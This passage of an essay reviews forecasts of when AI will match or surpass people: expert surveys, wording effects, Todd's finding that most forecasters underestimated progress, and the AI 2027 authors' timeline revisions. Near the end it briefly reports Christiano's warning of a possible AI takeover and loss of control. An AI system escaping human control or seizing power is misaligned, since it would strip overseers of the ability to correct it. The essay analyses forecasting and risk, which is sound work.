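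The sample was not very representative. Toby Walsh complained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and were likely to be optimistic. This affected the dates less than the predictions about what would follow. The median date was 2040 among the AGI group and 2050 among the most cited researchers. The AGI group gave a 90% chance that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of the first such machine, while the most cited researchers gave 50%. For a takeoff within two years, the figures were 15% and 5%.

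*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had a better sample. In 2016 the team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents and non-respondents were fairly similar in seniority, citations and country of origin. Respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers," a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by about 2061.

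Survey respondents were also asked about the argument that an intelligence explosion could occur: once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

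### How the wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Respondents put a 50% chance 45 years away for tasks but 122 years away for occupations, although occupations are made up of tasks and the answers should have been about the same. They also thought that AI researchers would keep their jobs for at least another 80 years. That is hard to reconcile with the 45-year forecast, since employers would have little reason to keep the researchers once machines did every task better and more cheaply.

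A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Some people named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. Those who named years expected a wait nearly 30% shorter, after adjusting for where people had studied and a few other differences. Grace and colleagues did not know which version produced better forecasts, so they averaged the two. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected to wait 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected to wait 74, a difference that expertise can't explain.

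The method of analysis adds further uncertainty. Each respondent gives only three points, so the analyst has to fit a curve to them and then combine the curves from all respondents. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how these choices affect the result. A single date for "what experts think" therefore suggests far more precision than the answers contain.

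Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, some of which can now be scored. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. They were much too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition, around 2050, and to produce publishable mathematics routinely and without help around 2059. AI has already reached the first milestone and come a long way toward the second. But they also expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, and robots could not do so by then.

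For several years the main forecast hardly moved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a separate survey in 2019 that put the 50% date at 2060. Those who had also taken part in 2016 moved their dates later, from 2062 to 2076, but they were so few that this could be chance. The dates then dropped sharply in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covered 2,778 researchers and used nearly the same questions as before. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the date for machines that outperform people at every task was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The date for the automation of all jobs moved 48 years earlier, but only to 2116, so the strange gap between the two dates remained.

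The latest survey in the series, from December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a great open problem in mathematics around 2054. AI solved one in 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

### Too slow since 2025

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups with eighteen months of AI progress. He found that most people, including himself, had expected too little progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI more than experts did. The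 heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who took their six-month forecasts to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

Some groups underestimated AI progress, but participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 were about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional, and half of the participants expected AI to surpass people at every mental task by 2030. Their accuracy on one-year forecasts of test scores counts in their favor, but such forecasts are much easier than predicting when AI will be able to do everything.

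Longer-range forecasts still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, the experts, superforecasters and members of the public on a large panel all expected the best AI to manage tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. By Todd's account, AI had already reached three hours in April. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the same panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The panel's definition of AGI was AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee asks how anyone could score that prediction.

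### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025. It describes month by month how an American company hands over its research to AI during 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant this as the single most likely course of events, not as their median date for superintelligence. Todd cites their estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he looked at. But it underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In the scenario, the largest one is earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

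Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their dates several times. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that by late 2029 a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved this date to mid-2028. They had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months, and Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. That change came from his judgment of what the system would need rather than from measured progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any time horizon would be long enough. They added estimates based on programmers'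 productivity and on revenue, which made little difference to the dates.

METR's report on Anthropic did more to change the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In November, they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They define this as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to do all office work arriving before 2028.

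They reached this conclusion in several ways. They extended the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line, assuming no further speedup, and got a date in the second half of 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from their own mathematical model. They took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a pace that had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the model, so they kept only the runs that matched it.

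That last method is the least convincing. If fewer than one in twenty-five of a model's runs match reality, the model may well be wrong, and then the runs that happen to match are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues tried to find where the model had failed but reached no firm answer. The simpler methods don't have this problem, but most depend on evidence from a single company, and METR itself found that evidence hard to interpret.

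Others have also given early dates. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who had defended gradual change against Yudkowsky in the 2021 exchange, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia. He was warning about a loss of control, which could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

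Sarma and colleagues regard the general move toward earlier dates as a real signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But these methods are not independent. Survey respondents and traders see the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts, so they could be overreacting together.

### What a date can say about an explosion

Good argued that if people build an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion will follow. His failed dates bear only on whether and when people will build one. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first human-level AI, and a wait that long would not make his other two premises stronger or weaker. A correct forecast would not settle the dispute either. If an AI matches people at everything in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but Walsh could still be right that the machine will not improve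 itself much faster than people could.

The early failed forecasts count slightly against Good's version of the intelligence explosion. He thought that once engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, twice the money might buy an ultraintelligent one. He badly underestimated how hard it would be to build the first machine, and he had no better evidence about the second.

The recent errors in the other direction could support an explosion, since forecasts that extend a steady trend will be too low if progress is accelerating. They could also mean that progress sped up once and forecasters did not believe it. Todd says this second explanation accounts for a large part of his own early mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he was unsure whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He would have done better by assuming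 that the new trend would continue.

Better evidence would come from forecasters who assumed the faster trend and still underestimated progress, year after year. Lifland and colleagues come closest so far, because their model already included the faster trend and some feedback from AI research. They have found a forecast too slow in this way once, less than three months after making it.
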